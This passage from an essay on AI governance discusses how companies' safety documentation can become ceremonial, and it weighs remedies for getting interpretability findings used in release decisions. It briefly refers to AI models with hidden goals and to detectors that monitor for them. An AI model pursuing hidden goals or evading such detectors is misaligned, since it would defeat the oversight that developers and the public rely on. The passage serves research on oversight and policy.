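These views come from a small, mostly American group and predate the EU's adoption of its AI Act. The study didn't measure what companies did with the documents. Still, the concern has a precedent in employment law. Deng and colleagues describe research by the legal scholar Lauren Edelman on how American companies responded to anti-discrimination laws. The laws were vague, so companies set up procedures and departments to show they were complying. Courts came to accept these as evidence of good faith, even where companies hadn't changed how they treated employees.

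The reviewers recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. The EU code partly does this by calling for an explanation of how a company reached its decision. But a company could describe every meeting and signature without saying what result would have led it to wait.

Paperwork has some value even when it doesn't change the decision it describes. If a company reports a worrying finding about one model in its system card, outsiders can ask whether the next model has the same problem. This works only if companies keep reporting the same measurements after the results get worse.

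### Which remedies could work for interpretability?

AI developers have tried some of these remedies in part, but mostly without measuring the effect.

| Remedy | What it could mean for interpretability | Status at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report problems while people can still fix them | Flag odd behaviour during training | Anthropic does this, but hasn't published a comparison with later reporting |
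| Switch off checks that people ignore | Count how often staff act on each detector's flags | Untested |
| Let specialists block a change | Let alignment staff hold back a model | Partly tried in Anthropic's 24-hour review, where research leaders had the final say |
| Design the tool with its users | Design the summary with the leaders who will read it | Untested |
| Customer demand | Customers ask for evidence about a model's internals | Untested for release decisions |
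| Legal duty | Regulators ask for such evidence | Untested |

Better timing is the most promising way to get safety tools used. Anthropic monitors activations during training, which has already let staff fix some problems long before a launch. A developer could also run the controlled comparison that Facebook didn't. It could send a random half of its flagged problems straight to whoever designed the training task, put the rest in a weekly list, and count how many problems staff fixed in each group.

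Google's 10% limit on false alarms would be a mistake for some detectors. In the earlier example of a test for hidden faults, nearly three quarters of the flags were false alarms. Google's rule would switch that test off, even though a single flag could justify a delay. The rule makes more sense for detectors that raise frequent alarms about minor problems. Rare alarms about hidden goals are more like Zoncolan's security alarms and should go to specialists with time to investigate. Facebook's specialists could also block a change, whereas senior leaders make the final decision on a release at the AI developers whose procedures are public.

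Involving users in the design of safety tools would have to include the executives who act on the findings. Alignment staff need this less because they often work closely with the people who build their tools. Researchers could show executives several write-ups of findings from earlier models and ask what they would have done in response to each. This would show which summaries they misunderstand before a real launch depends on one.

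Customers are unlikely to create much demand for evidence about hidden goals, because they can't easily check what a developer reports about its model's internals, and much of the harm from a misaligned model could fall on other people. They have an obvious interest in probes that make monitoring cheaper, which some products already use.

Regulators can spread a good method by requiring it more easily than they can bring one into existence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* distinguishes problems on which scientists don't yet agree from problems where companies fail to apply what scientists already agree on. Interpretability evidence mostly belongs in the first group. If regulators required it now, companies could choose whichever analysis looked most reassuring, much as Kawakami's participants feared they would choose which models to document. Regulators could instead require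 developers to state, before testing begins, which results would delay a release. That requirement would apply to any kind of evidence, and regulators wouldn't have to wait for interpretability methods to improve before imposing it.
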